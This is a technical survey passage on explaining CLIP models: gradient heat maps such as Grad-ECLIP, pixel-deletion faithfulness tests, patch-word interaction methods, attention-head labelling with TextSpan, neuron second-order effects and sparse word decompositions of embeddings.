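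In practice the softmax puts nearly all its weight on a few patches, which leaves the map almost empty. Grad-ECLIP therefore swaps $a_i$ for a looser spatial weight $\lambda_i$, which rescales the query-key matches so that the worst patch gets 0 and the best gets 1. It also sets negative contributions to zero:

$$
H_i=\max\Big(0,\;\lambda_i\sum_c w_c v_{ic}\Big)
$$

Suppose two channels have weights 2 and −1. A patch showing a dog has content (0.6, 0.2) and a spatial weight of 0.9, so it scores $0.9\times(1.2-0.2)=0.9$. A patch of grass has content (0.1, 0.5) and a spatial weight of 0.8, so it scores $0.8\times(0.2-0.5)=-0.24$, which is set to 0. The grass has almost as much spatial weight as the dog, but its content makes its score negative.

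The text encoder collects its output in an end-of-text token, as the image encoder does in the class token, so the same formula gives each word a score. Zhao and colleagues use only the last layer for images and add up the last eight layers for text, because these choices did best on the faithfulness tests.

### Deleting and inserting pixels

The deletion test removes pixels in order of importance on the map and records how fast CLIP's accuracy falls. The insertion test adds pixels in the same order and records how fast accuracy rises. Zhao and colleagues ran both on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, changing 0.5% of the pixels at each of 100 steps, and averaged zero-shot accuracy over the steps. One rival method was M2IB, from *Visual Explanations of Image-Text Representations via Multi-Modal Information Bottleneck Attribution* (Wang, Rudner and Wilson, 2023). It adds noise to CLIP's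 intermediate features and learns, for one image and caption, which features must stay clean for the two to match.

| Method | Basis of the map | Deletion, % (lower is better) | Insertion, % (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | Attention weights in the last layer | 38.3 | 24.9 |
| Rollout | Attention weights combined over all layers | 40.8 | 28.0 |
| Grad-CAM | Gradients at a layer's output | 34.2 | 26.8 |
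| M2IB | Features that must stay free of noise | 36.3 | 33.5 |
| GAME | Attention weighted by gradients, over all layers | 33.6 | 36.1 |
| MaskCLIP | Similarity between patch contents and the text | 28.5 | 33.4 |
| CLIPSurgery | The same, in a modified architecture | 31.2 | 38.3 |
| Grad-ECLIP | Gradients, patch contents and spatial weights | 24.6 | 38.4 |

Grad-ECLIP does clearly best on deletion and ties with CLIPSurgery on insertion. The hottest point of its map fell inside the labelled object in 89% of images, against 58% for CLIPSurgery. Zhao and colleagues rightly don't count this as evidence of faithfulness. If CLIP recognises a snowboard by the snow around it, a faithful map should highlight the snow, which lies outside the labelled object.

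They also asked 34 people to guess which of two captions CLIP would score higher. Accuracy rose from 67.6% without the maps to 80.0% with them. But everyone answered without the maps first, so practice may explain part of the gain.

### Colours, positions and abstract words

Zhao and colleagues then used the maps to study which words CLIP can handle. For 50 computer-generated scenes of simple objects, they made maps for words such as "red" or "left" and compared each map with the outline of the objects that fit the word. The average cosine similarity was 0.67 for colour, 0.60 for shape, 0.58 for material, 0.46 for size and 0.28 for position. Adding "left" to "sphere" did not change how well the map matched the correct object.

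For photographs, the map for a phrase was close to the sum of the maps for its words. When the phrase was "white horse" and the picture had horses but none that were white, the map still highlighted the horses. Zhao and colleagues infer that CLIP splits a phrase into words and adds up their matches with the image.

They also scored the 1,000 most frequent words in a set of MS-COCO captions. Words that people rate as more concrete tended to matter more, and concreteness accounted for about a third of the variation ($r^2=0.32$). Word frequency did not seem to explain this. However, CLIP's training captions are private, so the frequencies came from OpenWebText, a collection of web articles, and these can differ from the frequencies in captions.

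These conclusions are plausible, but they depend on the maps. A poor map for "left" could mean that CLIP ignores the word, or that the method doesn't show how CLIP uses it. Comparing CLIP's scores for "left sphere" on an image and its mirror image would be a way to test, without any map, whether CLIP uses the word.

### The altered attention layer

A more serious problem with the derivation is that Grad-ECLIP merges the heads of the layer it explains into one before it computes the score and the gradient, and does not retrain the model afterwards. Each attention layer in the model used here has 12 heads with separate attention weights.

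Cui and Fan (2026), in *Debunking Grad-ECLIP*, found that merging the last image layer reduced CLIP's accuracy on 10,000 ImageNet-V2 images from 55.9% to 2.2%, so the gradient comes from a model that can barely classify the images. Cui and Fan have a stake in this result, since reviewers kept asking them to compare their own methods with Grad-ECLIP, but a drop this large is hard to dispute.

They also prove that

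$$
\frac{\partial S}{\partial a_i}=\sum_c w_c v_{ic}
$$

so the part of the Grad-ECLIP formula without the spatial weight measures how much the score would rise if the class token attended more to patch $i$. That is different from how much the patch contributed. The real attention weights would supply the missing factor, but Grad-ECLIP replaces them.

The deletion and insertion results are still valid, because the tests evaluate a ranking of pixels regardless of how it was produced. But the map is not a breakdown of CLIP's actual score. When Zhao and colleagues kept the heads separate, the map also highlighted some of the object's surroundings. They prefer the cleaner single-head version, though if CLIP uses the surroundings, that version omits part of what determines the score.

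### Pairs of patches and words

An ordinary classifier has one input, so we can ask how much each part of it matters. CLIP outputs the similarity between an image encoding and a caption encoding, and an image patch can raise that similarity only by matching something in the caption. For "a dog next to a car", one heat map can highlight both objects in the image and another can highlight both nouns in the caption, but neither shows that the similarity depends on a match between the word "dog" and the dog.

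Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions*, score every pair of a patch and a word instead. They compare the image $a$ and caption $b$ with two empty references, a black image $r_a$ and a caption $r_b$ made only of padding:

$$
f(a,b)-f(r_a,b)-f(a,r_b)+f(r_a,r_b)=\sum_{i,j}(a-r_a)_i\Big[\sum_k J^a_{ki}J^b_{kj}\Big](b-r_b)_j
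$$

The left side is the similarity $f$ after removing what the image or the caption would score without the other. On the right, $J^a_{ki}$ measures how strongly component $i$ of the image input affects component $k$ of the embedding, averaged over 50 steps between the black image and the real one. $J^b_{kj}$ does the same for the text. Adding up the components of each patch and each word gives a table of interactions between patches and words.

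The equation is exact apart from the averaging. Moeller and colleagues also treat the three reference terms as roughly zero, so that the table accounts for the whole score. This is doubtful for CLIP, since even the mismatched pairs in Cui and Fan's examples had similarities of about 0.14 and 0.16. Suppose a pair scores 0.30 and the reference terms are 0.15, 0.16 and 0.14. The table then adds up to 0.13, less than half of the score. The method also usually starts from a late hidden layer, where each patch vector already contains information from other patches.

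It nevertheless finds sensible pairs. In OpenAI's ViT-B/16, the patch with the strongest link to an object's name lay inside that object's box in 79.0% of MS-COCO cases, compared with 54.6% for the best rival method. When an image contained two named objects, a word's link to its own object was positive 97.1% of the time, and its link to the other object was negative 65.6% of the time. So a mismatch between a word and an object often lowers CLIP's score for the caption. About half of the clear failures involved objects that usually appear together, such as those in a bathroom.

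Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, reach pairs by a different route, called FIxLIP. They treat patches and words as players in a cooperative game, hide random subsets of them and record CLIP's similarity each time. They then fit

$$
\hat\nu(M)=e_0+\sum_{i\in M}e_i+\sum_{\{i,j\}\subseteq M}e_{ij}
$$

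where $M$ is the set of visible players, $e_i$ is the effect of one player alone, and $e_{ij}$ is the extra effect of two together. Each player stays visible with probability $p$, and the fitted pair terms are known as weighted Banzhaf interactions. Because CLIP encodes images and texts separately, the team can combine every masked image with every masked caption and get about two million similarities from far fewer runs of the encoders.

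The methods were compared on images made by joining four ImageNet pictures, with captions that named one to four of the objects. The score is the share of interaction strength with the correct sign, which is positive between a word and the picture of the object it names and negative elsewhere. Random guessing gives 0.25.

| Method | One object named | Four objects named |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.68 | 0.28 |
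| Moeller and colleagues | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| FIxLIP, $p=0.7$ | 0.83 | 0.85 |

Grad-ECLIP was bound to fail on captions with four objects, because a single map cannot link each word to its own picture. The failure is therefore little evidence of how accurate the map is otherwise.

FIxLIP did better than Moeller and colleagues' method in a test that deleted and inserted image patches and words together. It also models effects within the image and within the caption, which the other method leaves out, and it learns from masked inputs much like those in the test. In one example, the strongest interaction it found was between the word "doll" in the caption and a patch containing the printed word "dollar". CLIP's match between the image and the caption was partly based on printed text, as in the typographic attacks.

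The method requires considerable computation. A ViT-B/16 with 196 patches and 30 words has 25,425 pairs, so for large inputs the team first selects the most important patches and words, for instance the top 72. *ProxySHAP*, from *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026), estimates the same interactions with 1,000 to 100,000 model calls.

### Unnatural inputs

CLIP was trained on whole images, so an image with a third of its pixels missing is unlike almost anything in its training data. Accuracy may therefore fall partly because the image is unusual, and not only because important content is missing.

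The details of the test can reverse the result. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, Grad-ECLIP did better with its spatial weights than without them. Cui and Fan used 1,000 images and replaced 10% of the pixels at a time with random values. In their test, Grad-ECLIP did better without the spatial weights at every step.

One remedy, ROAR (remove and retrain), trains the model again on the damaged images so that they are no longer unfamiliar to it. Wang and colleagues ran a variant on CLIP. They replaced the quarter of each image's pixels that the heat map ranked highest with an average colour, fine-tuned CLIP on the result and measured its loss on intact images. On web photographs, the loss rose by 10.6% with M2IB's maps, 7.7% with GAME's and 2.3% with Grad-CAM's. M2IB's lead over GAME reverses the result of Zhao and colleagues' deletion and insertion tests. The survey *Explainable artificial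 intelligence (XAI)* (2025) reports that such disagreements are common for heat maps in general.

Retraining also changes what the test measures, from whether the frozen model uses the removed pixels to whether they were useful for learning. Another check, ROAD, keeps the model fixed and fills the gaps with values estimated from neighbouring pixels. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) notes that ROAD also addresses a subtler problem, that the shape of the hole can reveal the class. None of these CLIP studies reports a ROAD test.

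FIxLIP reduces the problem by choosing $p=0.7$, which keeps most of the input visible. This setting gave more faithful explanations when the test removed up to half of the input, while $p=0.3$ worked better when the test removed more. The parts that seem important therefore depend partly on how much of the rest of the input is missing.

In one experiment, Moeller and colleagues swapped an object in the caption for another plausible one. In 100 hand-made pairs, the similarity between image and caption fell 95.2% of the time, and so did the link between the swapped word and the object's region. In an automatically generated set, the similarity fell 89.1% of the time and the link 74.1%. This is the most convincing test of the group because it uses ordinary pictures and sentences instead of damaged inputs, but it checks only changes to the text.

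### Maps that ignore the model

A network's weights hold everything it has learned, so replacing them with random numbers should change any map that explains the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues tested this by randomising networks layer by layer and comparing the maps before and after. Some popular methods, including guided backpropagation, produced maps that hardly depended on the weights, as *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) recounts. Such a map works much like an edge detector, tracing the outlines in a picture regardless of what the network has learned.

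Wang and colleagues ran this check on CLIP, randomising its weights from the last layer towards the first, and M2IB's maps changed. They showed this with example pictures but did not measure how much the maps changed. Passing the check is only a minimum requirement, since a map can depend on the weights and still misrepresent what the model does.

The main evaluation of Grad-ECLIP does not include a randomization check. The method's formula uses the model's gradients, keys and contents, so its maps would probably change if the weights were randomized. But Cui and Fan's experiment gives some reason for concern, because merging the heads ruined CLIP's ability to classify, yet the maps still looked good. The merged model kept its trained weights, so this is not the same as failing the 2018 test, but it shows that a good-looking map is not evidence that the model works.

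Adebayo and colleagues also proposed training a second network on shuffled labels and checking that its maps differ from the original network's. For CLIP, this would mean training a new model on images paired with the wrong captions, which requires more than the finished weights.

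## Attention heads labelled with text descriptions

Heat maps show which parts of an image contribute to its match with a text, so they cannot show how much the match depends on a property with no specific location, such as the number of objects or the season. Gandelsman and colleagues instead split CLIP's image embedding into contributions from each attention head, then used CLIP's text encoder to find sentences describing each contribution.

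### From layers to heads and patches

Most of the layer updates that add up to an image embedding have little direct effect. Mean-ablating the direct effects of all the MLPs lowered ImageNet accuracy by only about one point in ViT-L, 3.2 points in ViT-B and 1.7 in ViT-H. Doing the same to the early attention layers also made little difference, but accuracy fell drastically once the last four were included. Gandelsman and colleagues therefore concentrated on those four layers, which contain 64 heads in ViT-L.

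An attention update is itself a sum over heads and positions. The contribution of position $i$ through head $h$ of layer $l$ is

$$
c_{i,l,h} = P\,\alpha_i^{l,h}\,W_{VO}^{l,h}\,z_i^{l-1}
$$

Here $z_i^{l-1}$ is the vector at position $i$ before the layer, $\alpha_i^{l,h}$ is the attention weight that the class token gives it, $W_{VO}^{l,h}$ is a fixed matrix that determines what the head passes on, and $P$ is the projection into the joint space. Adding these terms over all positions gives one vector per head:

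$$
c_{\text{head}}^{l,h}=\sum_{i=0}^{N} c_{i,l,h}
$$

Adding the contributions over layers and heads gives one vector per patch. The head vectors and patch vectors both lie in the joint image-text space, so the dot product of one of these vectors with a caption's embedding measures how much that head or patch adds to the match between image and caption.

Layer normalisation complicates the sum. Just before the projection, the model subtracts the mean $\mu$ of the class token's components, divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$, and applies a learned scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$. Since $\mu$ and $\sigma$ depend on the whole vector, no single term determines them. Gandelsman and colleagues record both while the model processes an image and then treat them as constants. Apart from a tiny term for numerical stability, this gives

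$$
\mathrm{LN}(x)=\frac{\gamma}{\sigma}\,x-\left(\frac{\mu\gamma}{\sigma}-\beta\right)
$$

The decomposition absorbs the factor $\gamma/\sigma$ into $P$ and divides the remainder equally among the terms $c_{i,l,h}$. The equal split is only a convention. Removing a head from the running model would also change $\mu$ and $\sigma$, which the decomposition holds fixed.

### TextSpan

The simplest way to label a head would be to find the caption closest to its average output. But the average is the same for every image, so it reveals nothing about the differences between images that the head registers. TextSpan, the algorithm that Gandelsman and colleagues propose, looks for texts along which the head's output varies most. For head outputs $c_1,\dots,c_K$ on $K$ images, with average $c_{\text{avg}}$, a set of texts $\mathcal{T}$ explains the variance

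$$
V(\mathcal{T})=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big\lVert \mathrm{Proj}_{\mathcal{T}}(c_k-c_{\text{avg}})\big\rVert^2
$$

where $\mathrm{Proj}_{\mathcal{T}}$ keeps only the part of a vector that lies in the space spanned by the texts' embeddings. No formula gives the best set directly, so TextSpan builds one greedily:

1. Project every candidate text onto the space that the head's outputs span.
2. Take the dot product of each text with each output, and choose the text whose dot products vary most across images.
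3. Remove the chosen text's direction from all the outputs and all the remaining texts.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the set has the desired size.

The procedure resembles principal component analysis, except that every direction has to come from a text in the pool.

Suppose a head has two-dimensional outputs, which for four images are (3, 1), (−3, 1), (3, −1) and (−3, −1). The pool has three texts:

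| Text | Direction | Variance in round 1 | Variance in round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "snowy scene" | (1, 0) | 9 | chosen already |
| "white object" | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| "polar bear" | (0.6, 0.8) | 3.88 | 0.64 |

TextSpan chooses "snowy scene" first. Step 3 then sets the first coordinate of every vector to zero, which leaves outputs of (0, 1) and (0, −1) and shortens "polar bear" to (0, 0.8). TextSpan chooses "white object" second.

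If the pool lacks "white object", TextSpan labels the second direction "polar bear", which only partly describes the whiteness the head registers there. The explained variance doesn't show this mismatch, because "snowy scene" and "polar bear" also span the whole plane and account for all the variation.

TextSpan's labels depend on the images as much as on the pool of descriptions. With only the first two images, the second coordinate is always 1, so TextSpan cannot reveal that the head responds to whiteness. Labelling a head's weights rather than its outputs avoids this dependence on images.

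### The heads of ViT-L

For the main pool, Gandelsman and colleagues asked ChatGPT for general descriptions of images. After a first look at the results, they asked for more examples of patterns they had noticed, such as colours and letters, and ended up with 3,498 sentences. These are some of the top descriptions:

| Layer and head | Examples from the top five | Role assigned |
|---|---|---|
| 22, 1 | "A semicircular arch", "An oval" | Shapes |
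| 23, 10 | "Image with six subjects", "The number fifteen" | Counting |
| 21, 11 | "Picture taken in Cyprus", "Photo captured in the Arizona desert" | Geographic location |
| 22, 8 | "A photo with the letter V" | Letters |
| 22, 7 | "Crisp autumn leaves", "Posed shot" | None given |
| 22, 9 | "A photo of food", "Hands in an embrace" | None given |

The letter head is the same general kind of head as the text-reading heads that make typographic attacks work. Head 7 of layer 22 has four descriptions of seasons and one of a pose, while the descriptions for head 9 have no evident theme.

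To test the descriptions, Gandelsman and colleagues replaced each late head's output with its projection onto 60 texts, and the rest of the network's contributions with their averages. The model still reached 72.77% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 75.25% for the intact model. But the output of each head in ViT-L can vary in only 64 dimensions, and 60 directions span nearly all of that space, so high accuracy with 60 texts is weak evidence that the labels are right. A more informative result is that, at every size from 10 to 60 directions per head, ChatGPT's sentences preserved more accuracy than the same number of common English words or random directions.

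Image searches provide evidence about a head's role without relying on text labels. If two images produce similar outputs in the colour head, they should have similar colours. In the published examples, a search using the colour head matched an image with others of black-and-white objects, and a search using the counting head returned images with two objects. These examples support the assigned roles, but Gandelsman and colleagues did not measure how often the searches succeed.

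They offer three possible reasons why some heads lack a clear role. The head may not correspond to any coherent property, the pool may lack the right description, or several heads may have a role only in combination. Even when a head's role seems clear, this can depend partly on which descriptions the pool contains. If the pool has many sentences about colours, a head that varies with colour is more likely to get five colour descriptions, whatever else it responds to.

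*Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*, by Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024), supports the idea that heads work in combination. They mapped the components of other vision transformers into CLIP's joint space and found that one component could carry several properties, such as shape or colour, and that a property could require several components. They therefore scored each component-property pair instead of assigning fixed roles. *DeAR* (2026) keeps the labels but measures how widely a head's descriptions spread over different concepts, and sorts heads into specialised, mixed and general.

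### Removing the background from bird photographs

If a head's label is right, removing the head should have a predictable effect. Researchers can test this with the Waterbirds dataset, which combines photographs of waterbirds and landbirds with backgrounds of water or land. CLIP often misclassifies a bird on the wrong background. The background is a spurious cue, meaning it correlates with the answer but isn't part of what the model should classify.

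Gandelsman and colleagues marked by hand all heads whose descriptions concerned geographic location or the setting of an image, and mean-ablated their direct contributions. Zero-shot accuracy changed as follows, in percent:

| Group | ViT-L | ViT-H |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 93.1 → 92.1 | 69.8 → 62.3 |
| Waterbird on land | 66.2 → 77.8 | 37.2 → 43.3 |
| Landbird on water | 47.7 → 72.9 | 71.0 → 87.9 |
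| Landbird on land | 94.8 → 94.9 | 96.4 → 98.0 |

Removing the location heads made the background matter much less in both ViT-L and ViT-H. In ViT-H, the difference in accuracy between waterbirds on water and on land shrank from 32.6 to 19.0 points, and the difference for landbirds shrank from 25.4 to 10.1. The usual measure, accuracy in the worst group, understates this improvement, since it rose by 25.2 points in ViT-L but only 6.1 in ViT-H. It stayed low in ViT-H largely because that model tends to label birds as landbirds on any background, and removing the heads did not correct that.

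As a control, the team removed ten random heads, repeated this five times and reported the best result. Worst-group accuracy in ViT-L reached 57.7%, compared with 72.9% when they removed the location heads. The labels clearly helped, but removing random heads still raised accuracy by ten points, so an improvement alone doesn't confirm that a label is correct. *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (2025) reports that removing a single unhelpful head can raise CLIP's mean retrieval recall by up to 1.2%.

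*Head Pursuit* (Basile, Maiorca and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter control for a related method in models that generate text, comparing the chosen heads with ten random sets that had the same number of heads in each layer. Reversing the sign of eight chosen heads in the language model Mistral-7B noticeably reduced its accuracy on questions whose answer is a country, while doing the same to the random sets had no significant effect. Such a control would make the Waterbirds experiment more convincing, because late heads have larger direct effects than early ones.

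Another weakness is that the heads are labelled by hand. In *Debiasing CLIP*, Yeo, Mao and colleagues (2025) object that this takes a lot of work and that people may disagree about what a set of descriptions means. When they repeated the TextSpan experiment, worst-group accuracy rose from 44.5% to 61.8% in ViT-L, a smaller gain than in the original study, and from 50.3% to 58.7% in ViT-H, a slightly larger one. Their starting accuracies also differ from the original ones, so labelling may not be the only reason the gains differ.

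They also tested CounterAnimal, a set of real photographs showing animals in usual and unusual surroundings, such as polar bears on snow and on grass. Removing the heads chosen with TextSpan lowered accuracy on the unusual photographs by 1.3 to 3.6 points in all three models. CLIP had to choose among all 1,000 ImageNet classes in this test, and scenery may help rule out many of them. The gain on Waterbirds evidently depends on the task having two classes and artificially swapped backgrounds.

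### Background or association?

A head could encode the fact that a picture shows water, or it could link water to the answer "waterbird". TextSpan can give both heads the same label, since both vary with the background. To tell them apart, Yeo and colleagues calculated how much each head's output $\hat z^{l,h}$ favours the right class $y$ over the wrong class $\bar y$:

$$
V^{l,h}=\langle P\hat z^{l,h},\,M_{\text{text}}(y)\rangle-\langle P\hat z^{l,h},\,M_{\text{text}}(\bar y)\rangle
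$$

where $M_{\text{text}}$ is CLIP's text encoder. They considered only birds on the wrong background, and compared the most influential heads in images that CLIP misclassified with those in images it classified correctly. Heads that stood out among the errors were candidates for the harmful association.

Yeo and colleagues next had CLIP classify the background instead of the bird, and looked for the heads that contributed most to the correct answer. Removing these heads harmed background recognition much more than removing the heads behind the bird errors did. Removing the heads behind the bird errors also did little harm when CLIP classified the bird and background together, as in "a photo of a landbird on ocean". They conclude that the heads behind the errors link the background to the class, and that knowledge of the background itself lies mainly elsewhere.

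This explanation fits both tests but may not hold generally, because in a dataset of people in various occupations, the same heads encoded gender and linked it to an occupation. Removing only the association heads was also not consistently better than removing the TextSpan heads. On Waterbirds, removing the association heads raised worst-group accuracy to 62.5% in ViT-B, 51.8% in ViT-L and 60.5% in ViT-H, while removing the TextSpan heads gave 62.3%, 61.8% and 58.7%. The full method reached over 71% in every model, but mainly because it also strengthened features of the birds in other heads.

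### Measuring how consistent a label is

*Pruning the Paradox* (Madasu, Lal and Howard, 2025) replaced human labelling with labelling by language models. ChatGPT receives a head's top five TextSpan descriptions and names the concept they share, guided by five examples labelled by hand. GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude then judge whether each description fits the concept. The head's Concept Consistency Score is the number of descriptions, from 0 to 5, that all three accept. One of the researchers judged 100 descriptions from each of three models and largely agreed with the language models.

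The share of heads that got full marks ranged from 16.7% in OpenAI's ViT-B/32 to 32.8% in the ViT-L/14 trained on LAION data. The score rates the five sentences rather than the head, so it is limited by the pool they were chosen from. In the toy example, a head labelled "snowy scene" and "polar bear" would probably look very consistent.

Madasu and colleagues then switched off either the fully consistent heads or those that scored 0 or 1. In OpenAI's ViT-B/16, accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, fell from 68.2% to 51.7% without the consistent heads and to 65.4% without the low-scoring ones. But the groups differ in size. By the published shares, the LAION ViT-L/14 has 21 fully consistent heads among the 64 examined and only three that scored 0 or 1, so removing the first group would probably lower accuracy more regardless of consistency. Comparisons with equal numbers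 of random heads correct for this, and the consistent heads still mattered more. There were exceptions, such as the LAION ViT-B/16, where accuracy on the ten-class CIFAR-10 was 75.4% without the low-scoring heads and 78.9% without the consistent ones.

When the location heads in a ViT-B/16 were switched off, its accuracy at naming the country of a photograph fell from 22.8% to 14.1%. Switching off heads for unrelated concepts had little effect. This is better evidence for the labels than a fall in general accuracy, because we can predict from a head's label which task should suffer.

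Removing the consistent heads also reduced a measure of gender imbalance in image searches for occupations, in all six models on one dataset of faces. The reduction was under four points in every model. Madasu and colleagues do not report the effect of removing random heads, so it is unclear whether social bias is concentrated in the consistent heads or weakens when the model loses part of its ability to match images with text.

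### Which patches contribute

Summing the terms $c_{i,l,h}$ over heads and layers instead of positions gives each patch's total contribution. The dot product of that contribution with the caption's embedding is the patch's score in a heat map. The scores add up to the part of the image-caption match that comes directly from attention to the patches. The map omits the MLPs and the class token's contribution to itself, but ViT-L still reaches 73.87% accuracy on ImageNet when both are replaced with their averages. The method does not change the model, unlike Grad-ECLIP, which merges the heads of the layer it explains.

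Gandelsman and colleagues subtracted the average map for all ImageNet class names, to remove what the maps have in common, and used a threshold to divide each image into object and background. They compared the result with hand-drawn outlines for 4,276 ImageNet images, using three measures. Pixel accuracy is the share of pixels labelled correctly. Mean intersection over union (mIoU) divides the overlap between the predicted and true regions by their combined area. Mean average precision measures how well the pixels are ranked, without a fixed threshold.

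| Method | Pixel accuracy, % | mIoU, % | Mean average precision, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) | 52.81 | 33.57 | 54.37 |
| Partial LRP | 61.49 | 40.71 | 72.29 |
| Rollout | 60.63 | 40.64 | 74.47 |
| Raw attention | 65.67 | 43.83 | 76.05 |
| Grad-CAM | 70.27 | 44.50 | 70.30 |
| Relevance combined with gradients | 69.21 | 47.47 | 78.29 |
| Patch contributions | 75.21 | 54.50 | 81.61 |

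The decomposition did best on all three measures. As with Grad-ECLIP, a good outline is not evidence of faithfulness. A high score also marks only the position where the class token picked up the information, and that information may have come from elsewhere in the image.

In *TraceCLIP*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) asked where in the network this local information is easiest to read. They averaged the vectors of the patches inside an object's box in a COCO photograph and compared the result with the names of possible categories. In ViT-B/16, they correctly named 11.3% of objects using the final patch vectors, and 43.1% using the contributions of the same patches to the class token in the last layer. In ViT-L/14, the figures were 8.7% and 47.1%.

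They then followed the patch vectors through the last layer of ViT-B/16. They could name 35.7% of objects correctly from the attention step's output, but only 15.1% after adding it to the existing patch vectors. Removing the differences between patches from the MLP's output did not restore the lost accuracy, so the MLP was not the main cause. The information is still present, but other content in the residual stream obscures it when an analyst compares a patch with text. This is consistent with CLIP's training, which matched only the class token with captions and never required the final patch vectors to resemble text.

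The full TraceCLIP method uses the contributions to estimate the boundaries between objects, then limits how far information spreads across them. It divided images into labelled regions with an average mIoU of 39.8% on five datasets, compared with 38.2% for the best earlier method that needs no training. Most of this score comes from spreading information between similar patches, which reached 37.5% without the contributions. When read directly, the contributions scored 25.6%, about the same as the 26.3% for the patches' contents without the class token's attention weights. The contributions are thus much more informative than the final patch vectors, but they only slightly improve how well the method divides images into regions.

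### Neurons that act through later heads

The head labels describe only direct effects, so they leave out information that MLP neurons write into the patch tokens and later heads carry to the class token. Switching off a neuron doesn't reveal its role, because other neurons often encode the same thing and make up for the loss.

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, therefore isolated one route, from a neuron through all later attention heads and then straight to the output. For neuron $n$ in layer $l$ and image $I$, this second-order effect is

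$$
\phi_n(I)=\sum_{m>l}\;\sum_{h,\,i} a_i^{m,h}(I)\,p_{n,i}(I)\,\big(P\,W_{VO}^{m,h}\,w_n\big)
$$

The neuron's activation at position $i$ is $p_{n,i}$, and $w_n$ is the fixed direction of its output. Head $h$ in a later layer $m$ applies attention weight $a_i^{m,h}$ to this output. The part in brackets is the same for every image, so only the activations and attention weights vary.

In OpenAI's ViT-B/32, averaging out the second-order effects of all neurons in layer 9 reduced ImageNet accuracy to 29.6%. Averaging the neurons' activations instead, which lets later layers compensate, reduced it to 52.3%. Each neuron's second-order effect was important for fewer than 2% of images. Replacing each effect with a single direction in the joint space, scaled for each image, barely reduced accuracy. That direction explained only 48.2% of the variance in layer 9, which suggests that much of the remaining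 variance matters little for classification.

They described each direction as a weighted sum of a few text embeddings. Many neurons combined unrelated concepts. One had large effects on images of both cars and boats, and its description included "yacht" and "cabriolet".

If the same neurons respond to two unrelated things, adding one of them to a picture might make CLIP detect the other. The team gave a language model words for things that shared neurons in this way, asked it to write scenes that included them, and had an image generator draw the scenes. Of 100 generated pictures of dogs, CLIP classified an average of 22.7 as deer. Words chosen only for their similarity to the class names caused an average of 3.3 errors, and words from random neurons caused 0.3. The rates for the four other pairs of classes were lower, between 5.3 and 8.0, but the neuron-based words caused more errors than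 every alternative for each pair. The result is good evidence for the descriptions because they predicted errors on new images. The method ignores how neurons change the attention weights and how they affect one another.

This analysis doesn't carry over directly to CLIP's ResNet models. They apply a nonlinear function after each residual addition, so their output isn't a sum over layers. Only the last step, where attention heads combine the final block's neurons into the embedding, is easy to split. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (Bu and Gandelsman, 2025) splits that step into the contributions of each neuron-head pair.

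In OpenAI's RN50x16, replacing the contribution of each neuron-head pair with a single direction left ImageNet accuracy unchanged at 70.7%. Doing the same for whole neurons reduced it to 66.9%, and using four directions per neuron gave only 70.0%. A neuron's effect therefore depends on which attention head it passes through. Keeping the most important 20% of pairs and replacing the rest with their averages reduced accuracy by about five percentage points.

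Neuron-head pairs can also be more specific than single neurons. Neuron 624 responds to butterflies in general, while its pairing with head 21 responds most to butterflies on clothing. Some unrelated images still appear among the pair's strongest responses, so a pair does not always represent a single concept either. The pair's text description consists of "butterfly", "roses" with a negative weight, and "grizzlies", with no term for clothing. TextSpan's description of head 21, "slr", "vantage" and "jetta", does not help explain the pair's responses.

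## Embeddings and weights rewritten as combinations of words

TextSpan gives each attention head a ranked list of descriptions but doesn't measure how much of each one a particular vector contains. Other methods write a single vector as a weighted sum of text embeddings. The sum is sparse, so it uses only a few words out of many thousands, and non-negative, so it can add words but never subtract them. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, applied this idea to image embeddings. Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, applied it to the weights of the attention heads, so their method doesn't need to run any images through the model.

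### One image as a weighted list of words

Bhalla and colleagues built SpLiCE's vocabulary from the 10,000 most common single words and the 5,000 most common two-word phrases in the captions of the LAION-400M dataset, after filtering out unsafe captions. They dropped near-duplicates, meaning entries whose embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.9.

Because of the modality gap, positive combinations of text embeddings don't reach the region where image embeddings lie. To correct for this, SpLiCE subtracts the average image embedding, estimated on MSCOCO, from each image embedding, and the average vocabulary embedding from each word embedding, then rescales the results to length one. As a check, the team decomposed the average image embedding and got words such as "flickr", "posed" and "pics", which suggests that subtracting it removes little beyond the fact that the input is a photograph.

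With $z$ for the centred image embedding and the centred word embeddings as the columns of a matrix $C$, SpLiCE solves

$$
\min_{w\ge 0}\;\lVert Cw-z\rVert_2^2+2\lambda\lVert w\rVert_1
$$

The first term measures how far the weighted sum of word embeddings is from the image embedding. The second is the sum of the weights $w$, which penalises every word used and drives most weights to exactly zero. A larger $\lambda$ strengthens this penalty and so gives a shorter list of words.

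Suppose an image embedding is (0.8, 0.6), and the vocabulary has "dog" at (1, 0), "snow" at (0, 1) and "sled dog" at (0.8, 0.6). With $\lambda=0.25$, the solution contains only "sled dog", with a weight of 0.75. Without "sled dog" in the vocabulary, the solution is "dog" at 0.55 and "snow" at 0.35. Both lists are reasonable, but removing one vocabulary entry changed the number of concepts for the same image from one to two.

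Bhalla and colleagues rule out negative weights because most concepts have no opposite, so it is unclear what "minus tiger" would mean. Even when a word has an antonym, CLIP doesn't place the two opposite each other. After centring, 71 antonym pairs had an average cosine similarity of 0.14, whereas opposite vectors would have −1. Allowing negative weights made the reconstruction slightly more accurate, but the words with negative weights often named things that were not in the picture.

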